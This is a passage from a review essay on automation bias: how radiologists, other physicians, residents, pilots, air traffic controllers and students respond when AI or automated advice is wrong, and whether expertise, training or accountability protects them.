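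The physicians also rated the quality of each piece of advice. Radiologists marked wrong advice down by one point on average, while the other physicians marked it down by only 0.4 points. The radiologists were much better at sensing a problem with the advice, yet half of their diagnoses on those cases were still wrong. Recognising that advice is weak is easier than working out the correct diagnosis, and a clinician who doubts the advice but has no alternative diagnosis may follow it anyway.

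Gaube and colleagues told some physicians that the advice they received came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, although human experts had written all of it. Radiologists rated advice labeled as AI lower, but the label did not change how accurate their diagnoses were. An expert's stated distrust of AI is therefore weak evidence that they will reject its errors. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice, although radiologists with more years in practice were more accurate overall.

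### Cancers that the AI tool misses

Most of the errors so far were visible to readers, who could assess them, such as a suspicious rating or a marked artery. Experienced readers do less well when the tool fails to flag an abnormality. In *Automation bias in action* (*Radiology*, July 2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes, then assessed them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The researchers had chosen the set so that the tool missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 healthy women.

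On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, which means a typical reader went from finding ten of them to finding five or six. The same readers read the same images both times, so this fall is much harder to attribute to difficult cases than the one in the earlier mammography experiment.

The false alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. Median specificity on those 14 healthy women rose from 21% to 39% with AI. A typical reader recalled eight or nine of the women for further tests, down from 11 when reading alone. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) concludes that radiologists handled the false alarms well, which is generous given that a typical reader still recalled more than half of the women.

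One healthy woman's mammogram shows how a false alarm from AI might even reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it when they worked alone. With AI, only two did, even though the tool displayed three prompts. Two prompts had suspicion scores of 35 out of 100 and the third had a score of 10. Readers may have taken such low scores to mean there was little to worry about.

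A single change in behavior could explain both main results. If readers became less willing to recall anyone unless the tool indicated a strong suspicion of cancer, they would miss more cancers and also send fewer healthy women for tests. In that case, the rise in specificity would not show that the readers were judging false alarms more skilfully. The order of the rounds could also have contributed, because all the readers did the unaided round first.

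The eye-tracking results do not establish why sensitivity fell. On the cancers that the tool missed, readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane attributes the fall to this difference and writes that "the visual search itself contracted". But over a 30-second reading the difference is about one glance, which is small next to a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and judged it harmless because the tool had not marked it.

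Earlier evidence points the same way. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 working screeners 60 cases, half of them cancers. The older software failed to mark 20 of the 30 cancers correctly, and the screeners recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. This was lower than the researchers expected, so they asked 19 other screeners to read the same cases without prompts. The second group found significantly more cancers, and the gap was widest for those the software had missed. The researchers could not assign screeners to the groups at random, but differences in qualifications are unlikely to explain the gap, because the group with prompts had more radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19).

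### Can prompts harm the best readers most?

Neither of these studies compared experts with beginners. The best evidence on whether skill protects against missed prompts comes from *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013), which reanalysed a trial in which 50 professionals each read 180 mammograms, 60 of them showing cancer, with and without the older kind of software. The original analysis found no significant overall effect of the software and no sign that more and less able readers responded to it differently.

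Instead of counting years in practice, Povyakalo and colleagues measured how well each reader told cancers from healthy cases without the software:

Discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls 80% of women with cancer and clears 90% of healthy women scores 0.7, while one who recalls everyone or no one scores 0. The readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers measured the difficulty of each cancer as the share of readers who missed it without the software, then modelled how prompts changed the probability of a correct recall for each combination of reader and cancer.

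The software's prompts raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less discriminating readers on 45 relatively easy cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7) for the six most discriminating readers on the 15 hardest cancers. Each of these six readers therefore missed about two more cancers with the prompts. The software had failed to mark most of the difficult cancers correctly, so the best readers appear to have missed cancers they would have found on their own.

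This is an exploratory result from six people, and the researchers set the boundaries between groups after looking at the data. It could also be partly luck. Readers who score highest in one round tend to score lower in the next, and since all 50 readers had recalled 18 of the 60 cancers, any lucky catches would be mostly among the harder ones. Povyakalo and colleagues doubted this explanation because a reader's discriminating ability had no statistically significant correlation with their sensitivity, but the p-value was 0.08, so luck remains possible.

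Experts could lose more from a missing prompt because the tool can only make people miss cancers they would have found without it. In a hypothetical case, an expert finds 70% of a set of difficult cancers alone and 45% when the tool does not mark them, while a novice goes from 30% to 20%. The expert loses 25 points and the novice 10, but the expert still finds more than twice as many cancers. A large fall among experts therefore does not mean that novices would be safer overseers.

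Missing prompts are also harder to check than false alarms. A false alarm marks a specific spot, where an expert can often recognise a harmless vessel or shadow within seconds. (Written advice from a language model may not point to a spot to inspect.) When the tool has marked nothing, the reader has to search the whole image for something that may not be there. In the three-step formula, this mainly affects k, the probability of checking, and knowing what cancer looks like doesn't help with an area the reader never examines. All three groups in the aneurysm study read faster with AI. Even the very experienced radiologists, whose responses to false alarms hardly changed, spent 23% less time on each scan.

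Many of those radiologists assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the tool to catch nearly every aneurysm, so they showed little concern about ones it might miss. Kim and colleagues had built their set of scans around false alarms, so the study did not test whether that trust was safe. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a separate eye-tracking study in which radiologists reading mammograms with AI support looked longer at the areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the AI is right but could leave a cancer unexamined if the AI fails to flag it.

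Omission errors therefore probably get past experienced readers more easily than commission errors do, but no experiment here tested both kinds of error on experts and novices using the same images. The pattern matters for sycophantic errors because a tool that marks nothing has much the same effect as one that agrees with the reader. A radiologist who is already inclined to clear a mammogram sees no marks and has no disagreement to resolve.

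### From test sets to clinics

These studies included far more AI errors than a hospital would tolerate, so their figures can't be used to estimate harm in routine care. The AI advice was wrong on 12 of the 40 test mammograms in the Dratsch experiment, on nine of the radiographers' 21 examinations and on 28 of the 60 mammograms in the Nottingham eye-tracking study. Frequent errors can also put people on their guard. In the radiography study, trust on a scale from 0 to 5 fell after just three examinations, from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. People using a tool that is wrong once in a hundred scans have less reason to be suspicious, so they might catch a smaller share of its errors than participants did in the laboratory. But clinicians may also take more care when a real patient depends on the decision.

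Disease is also much rarer in practice than in these experiments. Half of the cases in the 2004 screening experiment were cancers, as were two-thirds of those in the Nottingham set. In a 2025 article in Diagnostic Imaging, Wolfe, a professor at Harvard Medical School, puts the prevalence of cancer in North American screening at about 0.4% and notes that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. Omission errors could therefore be more of a problem in routine screening, where a reader might go through hundreds of healthy mammograms before reaching a cancer.

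The studies also define "experienced" differently. In the aneurysm study, the moderately experienced radiologists had spent five to six and a half years in radiology but only two or three in neuroradiology, while the very experienced ones were certified neuroradiologists. That comparison probably captures domain expertise better than years alone. The chest X-ray study compared specialties, which also reflects knowledge more than seniority. Only the 2013 reanalysis measured skill directly, and only it found harm among the best readers. Because it also examined mostly omission errors, it is impossible to tell whether its result differs because of the measure or the kind of error.

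Routine screening gives some idea of how radiologists treat AI alarms when their decisions affect patients. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, which involved about 55,000 women, an AI tool read mammograms alongside two radiologists. The trade publication DOTmed reports that clinicians recalled 4.6% of women whom only the AI tool had flagged, and 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. In both groups only one of the three readers had flagged the woman, but she was about three times as likely to be recalled if that reader was a radiologist. Radiologists do reject AI alarms in practice, but a low recall rate alone cannot show that they rejected the right ones.

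Evidence on omission errors in practice is more reassuring than the laboratory results. If AI support caused screeners to overlook many cancers, more cancers should surface between screening rounds. In the MASAI trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, which Sánchez reviews, there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with the standard reading by two radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance. Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%. Screeners may still have missed some cancers because the AI did not flag them, but the extra cancers found with its help at least made up for those misses. The totals do not show whether experienced screeners missed fewer cancers than their junior colleagues.

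## Does medical expertise protect against wrong advice from a language model?

Most AI tools for reading medical images give a score or mark a spot on the image. A language model can also explain a diagnosis in fluent prose, which might make a mistake harder to reject. The results of two recent studies seem to conflict on whether medical training protects people from such mistakes. In one, physicians did much worse when some of a chatbot's advice was wrong. In the other, wrong advice misled lay people badly but barely changed physicians' accuracy.

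### The two studies

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients from written descriptions, and could consult ordinary medical references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group anyone was in, scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

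In the preprint, the group with flawed advice scored 73.3% on average and the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed-advice group put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages understate the damage because they include the three patients for whom everyone received correct advice. If the errors did no harm in those three cases, and all six cases were about equally hard, the flawed-advice group would have put the right diagnosis first for about 62% of the patients with wrong advice. Some of those correct diagnoses probably came from physicians who never looked at the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of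 participants consulted ChatGPT.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, is the study that found physicians resilient. In it, 623 lay people decided whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanoma, a skin cancer. A group of 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of a wider range of skin diseases. An image classifier suggested a diagnosis for each photograph. Some participants saw only this diagnosis and the classifier's confidence in it, while others also saw a heatmap, similar photographs or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V.

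Lay people's accuracy rose by 6.1 points (4.9 to 7.4) with AI, from 69.7% to 75.8%. When the AI diagnosis was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points with written explanations and 8.6 points with the diagnosis alone. When the diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with explanations and 14.6 points without them.

Physicians benefited most from the AI diagnosis without an explanation, which raised the share of correct first choices by 25.8 percentage points (16.8 to 34.9). When the AI diagnosis was wrong, their accuracy changed by at most about two points with any type of explanation, and no change was statistically significant.

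### How much of the conflict comes from measurement

The studies measured the effect of wrong advice against different baselines. Qazi and colleagues had no group working without AI, so their 14 points are the difference between physicians given partly wrong advice and those given fully right advice. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis alone but made it with right advice adds to that difference, even if the wrong advice had no effect on them. Xu and colleagues compared physicians' answers with their own unaided answers, so a diagnosis they would have missed anyway doesn't count as harm.

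By the trial's measure, the physicians in the skin study were not resilient. Among those who saw only the diagnosis, the change in accuracy was 34.9 points worse when the diagnosis was wrong than when it was right (23.4 to 46.4). Among those who also read GPT-4V's explanations, the estimates imply a gap of about 22 points. Most of this gap is benefit the physicians missed, whereas lay people lost right answers they already had.

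The physicians' accuracy also had little room to fall, because their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. About half of them answered before seeing the AI diagnosis, and each saw two or three wrong AI diagnoses, which makes roughly 190 decisions. If they were right on 11.5% of those, wrong advice could have changed only about 22 correct answers. In the other cases, a physician could replace their own wrong diagnosis with the classifier's wrong diagnosis without changing their accuracy, so the study would not have recorded any harm from accepting the error.

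The three-answer format also makes it harder to tell whether physicians noticed the AI's errors. With AI, the physicians' first choice was right about 33% of the time, but the right disease was among their three answers about 60% of the time. They seem to have often added the AI diagnosis to the list without putting it first. A physician who does that with every suggestion will keep their own first choice when the AI diagnosis is wrong, even if they haven't noticed the error.

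In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu explains that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI diagnosis against their training. That is plausible for cases they know well. In this task, however, clinicians' initial diagnoses were usually wrong, so comparing one with the AI diagnosis would reveal a disagreement but not which one was right.

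### Students, physicians and lay people

Lay people and physicians did different tasks, so comparing their results reveals little about the effect of expertise. Xu and colleagues therefore also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called a participant "deferential" if that person was right only on photographs where the AI diagnosis was right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among participants with more knowledge of skin disease (2.2 to 12.4).

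This is better evidence that expertise helps, though the effect is modest. The label "deferential" is also a little misleading, because it would include a student who ignored the AI diagnosis completely but got two or three hard photographs wrong unaided. Part of the gap may therefore reflect diagnostic skill rather than willingness to reject advice. Deference did not fall steadily with years of practice. It was lower among participants with 10 to 20 years than among those with one to three, but not clearly lower among those with more than 20. Participants who did better on three short reasoning puzzles were also less deferential, which suggests that a habit of double-checking matters as well as medical knowledge.

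The lay results show how a little knowledge can fail to protect people. The participants first studied a standard checklist for melanoma, which starts with asymmetry and irregular borders, and practised on examples. The researchers had told GPT-4V to follow the same checklist in its explanations. In one case, the classifier mistook an abnormal but benign mole for melanoma, and the explanation included the words "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A participant could confirm this from the photograph, but to catch the error they would have needed to know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

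GPT-4V had to justify the classifier's diagnosis, whether right or wrong. A sycophantic model similarly gives reasons for what the user believes, but the physicians here could at least notice when the diagnosis differed from their own.

### Other differences between the studies

Qazi and colleagues planted their errors, while the errors in the skin study were the classifier's own. This probably affected the results, because a researcher can plant an error in a case that physicians would otherwise get right. The classifier did poorly on photographs with atypical symptoms or unexpected features, and people did better than it on some of them. Errors were also more common in the flawed-advice group, where half of the recommendations contained them, compared with about a fifth of the diagnoses that primary care physicians saw in the skin study.

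Specialty is a less likely explanation. Qazi and colleagues' trial recruited registered physicians without matching their specialties to the cases, and the physicians in the skin study were generalists who found the task mostly beyond them. If working outside one's field were the main danger, the skin study should have found more harm than the trial.

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that it shows the effect of misinformation in general. They have a point, because no group in the trial read the same errors in a textbook or heard them from a colleague. The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues also supports them, since physicians' accuracy did not depend on whether they believed the advice came from AI. But the objection is about what to call the effect, and a hospital that relies on physicians to catch a chatbot's errors has the same problem even if they would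 also have believed a colleague.

#### Seeing the advice first

Another possible explanation is timing, since physicians in the trial could open ChatGPT's recommendation before reaching their own diagnosis. In the skin study, Xu and colleagues assigned some participants to answer before seeing the AI diagnosis and others to see it first. Everyone made two decisions, and those who saw the AI diagnosis first made their second with it hidden.

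Deference was more common when the AI diagnosis came first, by 8.4 percentage points on average among lay people and by 19.0 points among physicians who read GPT-4V's explanations. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, describes clinicians in this condition as "noticeably more likely" to defer.

The evidence that seeing the AI diagnosis first increases deference is uncertain. Among physicians who read the explanations, those who saw it first deferred 12.1 points more after adjustment, but the confidence interval runs from 28.6 points more to 4.4 points less. Physicians who saw the bare diagnosis were about equally deferential in either order. Final accuracy hardly depended on the order for either lay people or physicians. In the published article's abstract, listed by Stanford University, the claim is only that showing the AI diagnosis first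 "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". Answering first is still a sensible precaution, since it takes little effort and gives an overseer something to compare the advice with, but the order effect is too uncertain to explain why the two studies' results differ.

### Dermatologists with a system that cites its sources

Specialists should be harder to mislead in their own field. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages behind its answer. The physicians rated whether each passage supported the answer, and could then change their own. CORA's wrong answers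 were its own mistakes rather than errors planted for the study.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, groups the 736 decisions by who was right at the start.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

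In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the specialist physicians' accuracy fell from 52% (48 correct) before they saw its answer to 34% (31 correct) afterwards. When they had started out right, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time (51.0% to 78.4%).

The bottom row, where the physician and CORA both started out wrong, matters most for sycophantic errors because a sycophantic model would produce many more such cases. No physician ended up with the right answer in any of these 44 decisions. Some had picked a different wrong option from CORA's, and the questions may have been especially hard, so the row does not isolate the effect of agreement. Chanda and colleagues' measures of reliance leave these decisions out, as such measures usually do.

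The cited passages seem to have strongly influenced whether physicians kept a correct answer. When physicians started with the right answer and thought none of the passages supported CORA's wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions (92%). When they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 (34.8%). No passage could really have established a wrong answer, but Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians mistook passages about the right disease or drug for evidence that CORA's answer was correct.

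Those are small numbers, and the physicians rated the passages after they had seen CORA's answer. A physician already persuaded by the answer might read a vague passage as support for it, so the rating could be a result of being convinced rather than the cause. Testing which explanation is right would require randomly attaching good or bad citations to the same answers.

Chanda and colleagues found gains in accuracy at every level of experience. They did not report how often dermatologists at each level resisted wrong advice, and with only 48 relevant decisions among 46 people, the comparison would have been very imprecise. The study shows that dermatologists can be misled within their own field, but it does not show whether the most experienced are misled less often.

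### Right category, wrong plan

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 radiology residents at two levels of training in a simulation. Ten residents were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. They were given 15 invented breast cases written by ChatGPT-4 Turbo. Each case had a written report of the scan findings, an AI estimate of the cancer risk and a sentence interpreting the estimate. Each resident saw some estimates that fitted the case and others that were wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents assigned a BI-RADS category and chose the next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

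| Residents | Right plan, correct estimate | Right plan, wrong estimate | Fall, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 (17.3 to 46.7) |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.3 (−8.5 to 11.2) |

The gap was widest for cancers. Early-stage residents chose the right plan in 12 of 25 decisions when the estimate was too low, compared with 23 of 25 when it was correct. Advanced residents chose the right plan in 24 of 25 decisions with the wrong estimate and 22 of 25 with the correct one. They could also tell correct estimates from wrong ones, with a median confidence of 5 out of 5 in correct estimates and 1 in wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 for early-stage residents.

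This is the strongest evidence here that specialty training protects people, but the conditions favored the advanced residents. The reports already described the findings, so participants didn't have to spot anything in an image. In the Dratsch experiment, which used real mammograms, even very experienced radiologists chose the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The simulation's correct answers also came from the consensus of two radiologists rather than biopsy results, which may have helped residents who had learned to read reports the same way.

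Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report 93 cases in which a resident faced a wrong estimate but still categorised the case correctly. In 18 of these (19.4%), the resident nevertheless followed the estimate when choosing a plan. In terms of the three steps to a catch, these residents judged the case correctly but did not act on that judgement. The radiologists who felt obliged to follow up aneurysm alarms they doubted were in a similar position. A wrong estimate may be particularly hard to ignore when it suggests cancer, because an unnecessary biopsy can seem safer than a missed tumour.

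The paper also concludes that trainees judge independently when they categorise a case but not when they decide what to do. Its totals do not support this. It reports that only 4.3% of evaluations combined a wrong category with the right plan. But residents with a wrong estimate chose the right plan 101 times, and at most 75 of those choices can have come with a right category, so at least 26 of 150 decisions (17%) combined a wrong category with the right plan. The residents also saw each case only once, so nobody knows whether the 18 would have chosen correctly without the estimate.

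### Training in AI and reminders to be careful

AI literacy training did not fully make up for the limits of medical knowledge in the Qazi trial. The model's errors lowered physicians' scores considerably, even though all of them had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They also had more than 12 minutes per patient and access to other references, so they had the time and means to check the advice.

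The training therefore did not make them immune, but without an untrained comparison group, the study cannot show whether it reduced the damage. Its lessons on writing prompts were of little use here because the researchers supplied the recommendations. General warnings that language models make mistakes give physicians a reason to check, which may raise k, but don't help them recognise which diagnosis is wrong.

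Other work on training leaves the same question open. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a randomised trial of whether access to a language model improves diagnosis among 60 physicians. All of them had training in AI, so the trial cannot show whether the training itself helps. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for medical students that combines a lecture on what AI can and cannot do with practice on a chatbot. Such practice seems more promising than a lecture alone if students see the chatbot make mistakes in cases they can check, since people normally trust an adviser less after noticing an error.

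*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a Lahore University of Management Sciences trial that began in January 2026, tests reminders at the moment of decision. Its registry entry describes a plan to randomise 50 physicians using ChatGPT-5.1. The intervention gives physicians a baseline accuracy figure to anchor their expectations and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Reviewers who do not know which group a physician is in look for uncritical acceptance of wrong recommendations. According to the listing by Decentrialz, every participant must have had at least ten hours of training on a language model, so the trial measures what nudges add to training.

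The two nudges should work differently. A baseline figure is the same for every recommendation, so it could make physicians reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice. A confidence signal for each case can direct their attention to the answers most likely to be wrong, if it is low for those answers. The intervention combines both nudges, so comparing these physicians with those who get neither cannot show which nudge made the difference.

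## How did trained pilots and other operators respond when automation was wrong?

By the 1990s, computers had taken over much of the work of monitoring an aircraft, and aviation researchers wanted to know what crews would do when the computers failed. They were already testing training, reminders and second opinions. Professional pilots and air traffic controllers made the same kinds of error as students. It is unclear whether professionals make fewer errors, because none of these experiments gave them and novices the same task.

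### Students with an imperfect monitoring aid

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. It appears to be the one published as *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced each event and told them how to respond.

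Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Even so, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct reading was on the screen. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

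The table shows the average number of correct responses. The middle row comes from subtracting the first row from the totals.

| Events | Number | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent or wrong | 12 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aided students did better over the whole session but worse on the events where the aid failed. The published abstract's statement that participants without automation outperformed those with it applies to those events, not to the session as a whole. With every event weighted equally, these rates imply that the aid would have done more harm than good only if it had failed on more than about one event in five. In a real cockpit, however, one missed event can matter more than dozens of correct responses.

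Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain the errors very well. The aided students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it, thinking on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. A better predictor was their feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map, which had a correlation of 0.66 with following wrong instructions. Students who thought the aid had given more bad instructions followed fewer of them, but this could be because a student has to check an instruction to find out that it is bad.

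### Professional pilots and remembered evidence

The students had a few minutes of practice and no knowledge of flying. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights with planted automation failures, including a false warning of an engine fire. The pilots normally flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens, so they were used to automation as well as flying.

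The pilots made errors too, and when they described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A pilot knows that abnormal engine readings should accompany an engine fire, for example, and may fill in such details after accepting the warning. A novice who didn't know what to expect would be unlikely to make this mistake.

An expert's own account is weak evidence that they checked an output. A pilot who sincerely but wrongly remembers an instrument confirming a warning will report having verified it and see no reason to look again. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording what people open, read or look at.

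### Complacency when a system is usually right

Automation researchers use "complacency" to mean that people check a system less when it has long been reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave volunteers a flight simulation in which an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers missed more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. This effect did not appear when watching the engines was their only task.

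Later work has found the same pattern. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator with several instruments to watch has good reason to watch one less closely if it is nearly always right.

Air traffic controllers are a good test of whether skill protects operators when automation is wrong, because finding aircraft on a collision course is central to their job. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers with a tool that detected such conflicts. The study simulated a proposed system called Free Flight, in which controllers would mostly monitor traffic instead of directing it. When the tool was reliable,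 the controllers performed better and had less mental work. When the tool was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

These controllers could find the conflict, so they did not lack the necessary knowledge. *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management* (Metzger, 2001) reports three simulations with professional controllers and attributes their worse performance with unreliable automation to where they looked. In the three-step formula, this means that k, the chance of checking, fell. The experienced screeners who missed unmarked cancers on mammograms showed a similar loss, though their eye movements explained less of it.

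In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research and concluded that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found automation bias in both groups, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Their evidence on experts includes the studies of pilots and controllers described above.

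That evidence shows that experts are not immune, but expertise could still make a difference. Metzger and Parasuraman compared the same controllers working with and without the tool, and Mosier and colleagues tested only pilots. Students might have been far worse than the controllers at spotting the same conflict, with or without the tool. "Practice" is also ambiguous. People who spend more hours with a system that rarely fails mostly see it work, which is unlikely to teach them to notice its failures.

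### A second crew member, training and accountability

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka tested whether a second person also helps catch automation errors in a second experiment with 144 students, who formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. They did the same flight task, again with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. In the pairs, both students were responsible for monitoring, but only the "pilot" pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" also had to solve multiplication problems.

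The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across all crews, students missed about 31% of the unannounced events. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss only about 10% of events, so adding a second person should have cut the misses by about two-thirds. Either the two students tended to miss the same events or the co-pilots left the monitoring to the pilots. The multiplication problems probably increased the misses, though real co-pilots have other work too. Skitka mentions a parallel simulator study in which two-person crews of actual pilots also showed automation bias, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

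The experiment also compared three kinds of training. Students who were told only that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones (64%). Those who were told that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31 (55%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Students who were also taught about automation bias and how to avoid its two kinds of error followed 2.59 (43%). Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect.

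Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias is therefore true only in the sense that training does not eliminate it. Explaining the bias to students reduced their commission errors by about a third. It did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because a student can decide to check each instruction but has no cue to check when the aid gives no instruction. Skitka reported only errors, so the trained students may also have ignored more of the good instructions.

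In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no significant effect. One likely reason is that airline pilots already expect to answer for their decisions, so an experimenter's request adds little.

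Pilots who said they felt personally accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues found this only when they looked back through the data, and they had not assigned any pilots to feel accountable. Careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. If so, trying to make other pilots feel accountable might not change how they fly.

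### Does knowing about AI help?

Understanding AI might also help operators resist bad advice, whatever their skill at the task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

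Horowitz and Kahn's index of "AI background" combined answers to two quiz questions about AI, exposure to AI through news and conversation, and experience with programming and AI applications. It did not measure knowledge of aircraft. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

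However, the low rate of changing answers at the top of the index could partly reflect good advice that people ignored, since someone who switches after right advice may be correcting an error. Some evidence suggests that these people were more discerning. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the accuracy of decisions after AI advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. The top of the curve is also uncertain, because only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

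The closest thing to a measure of task skill was the score on five practice rounds, in which participants were told after each answer whether it was right. Those who got none right changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. But this difference probably has as much to do with confidence as with skill. Participants averaged 2.65 out of five, when guessing between friend and enemy would average 2.5, and their scores varied only slightly more than guesses would. Many of those who did well in practice were probably lucky, and the feedback made them more confident.

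### Military cadets on the same task

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets knew more about AI and were much better at the task: they got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public. In the easier rounds, they followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

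Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for AI background, practice scores and other differences. Neither AI background nor practice score significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the cadets' advantage must come largely from something else. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education, but motivation, the kind of person who applies to West Point, or the three years between the two surveys could also explain it. The cadets were still students, not officers or specialists in recognising aircraft.

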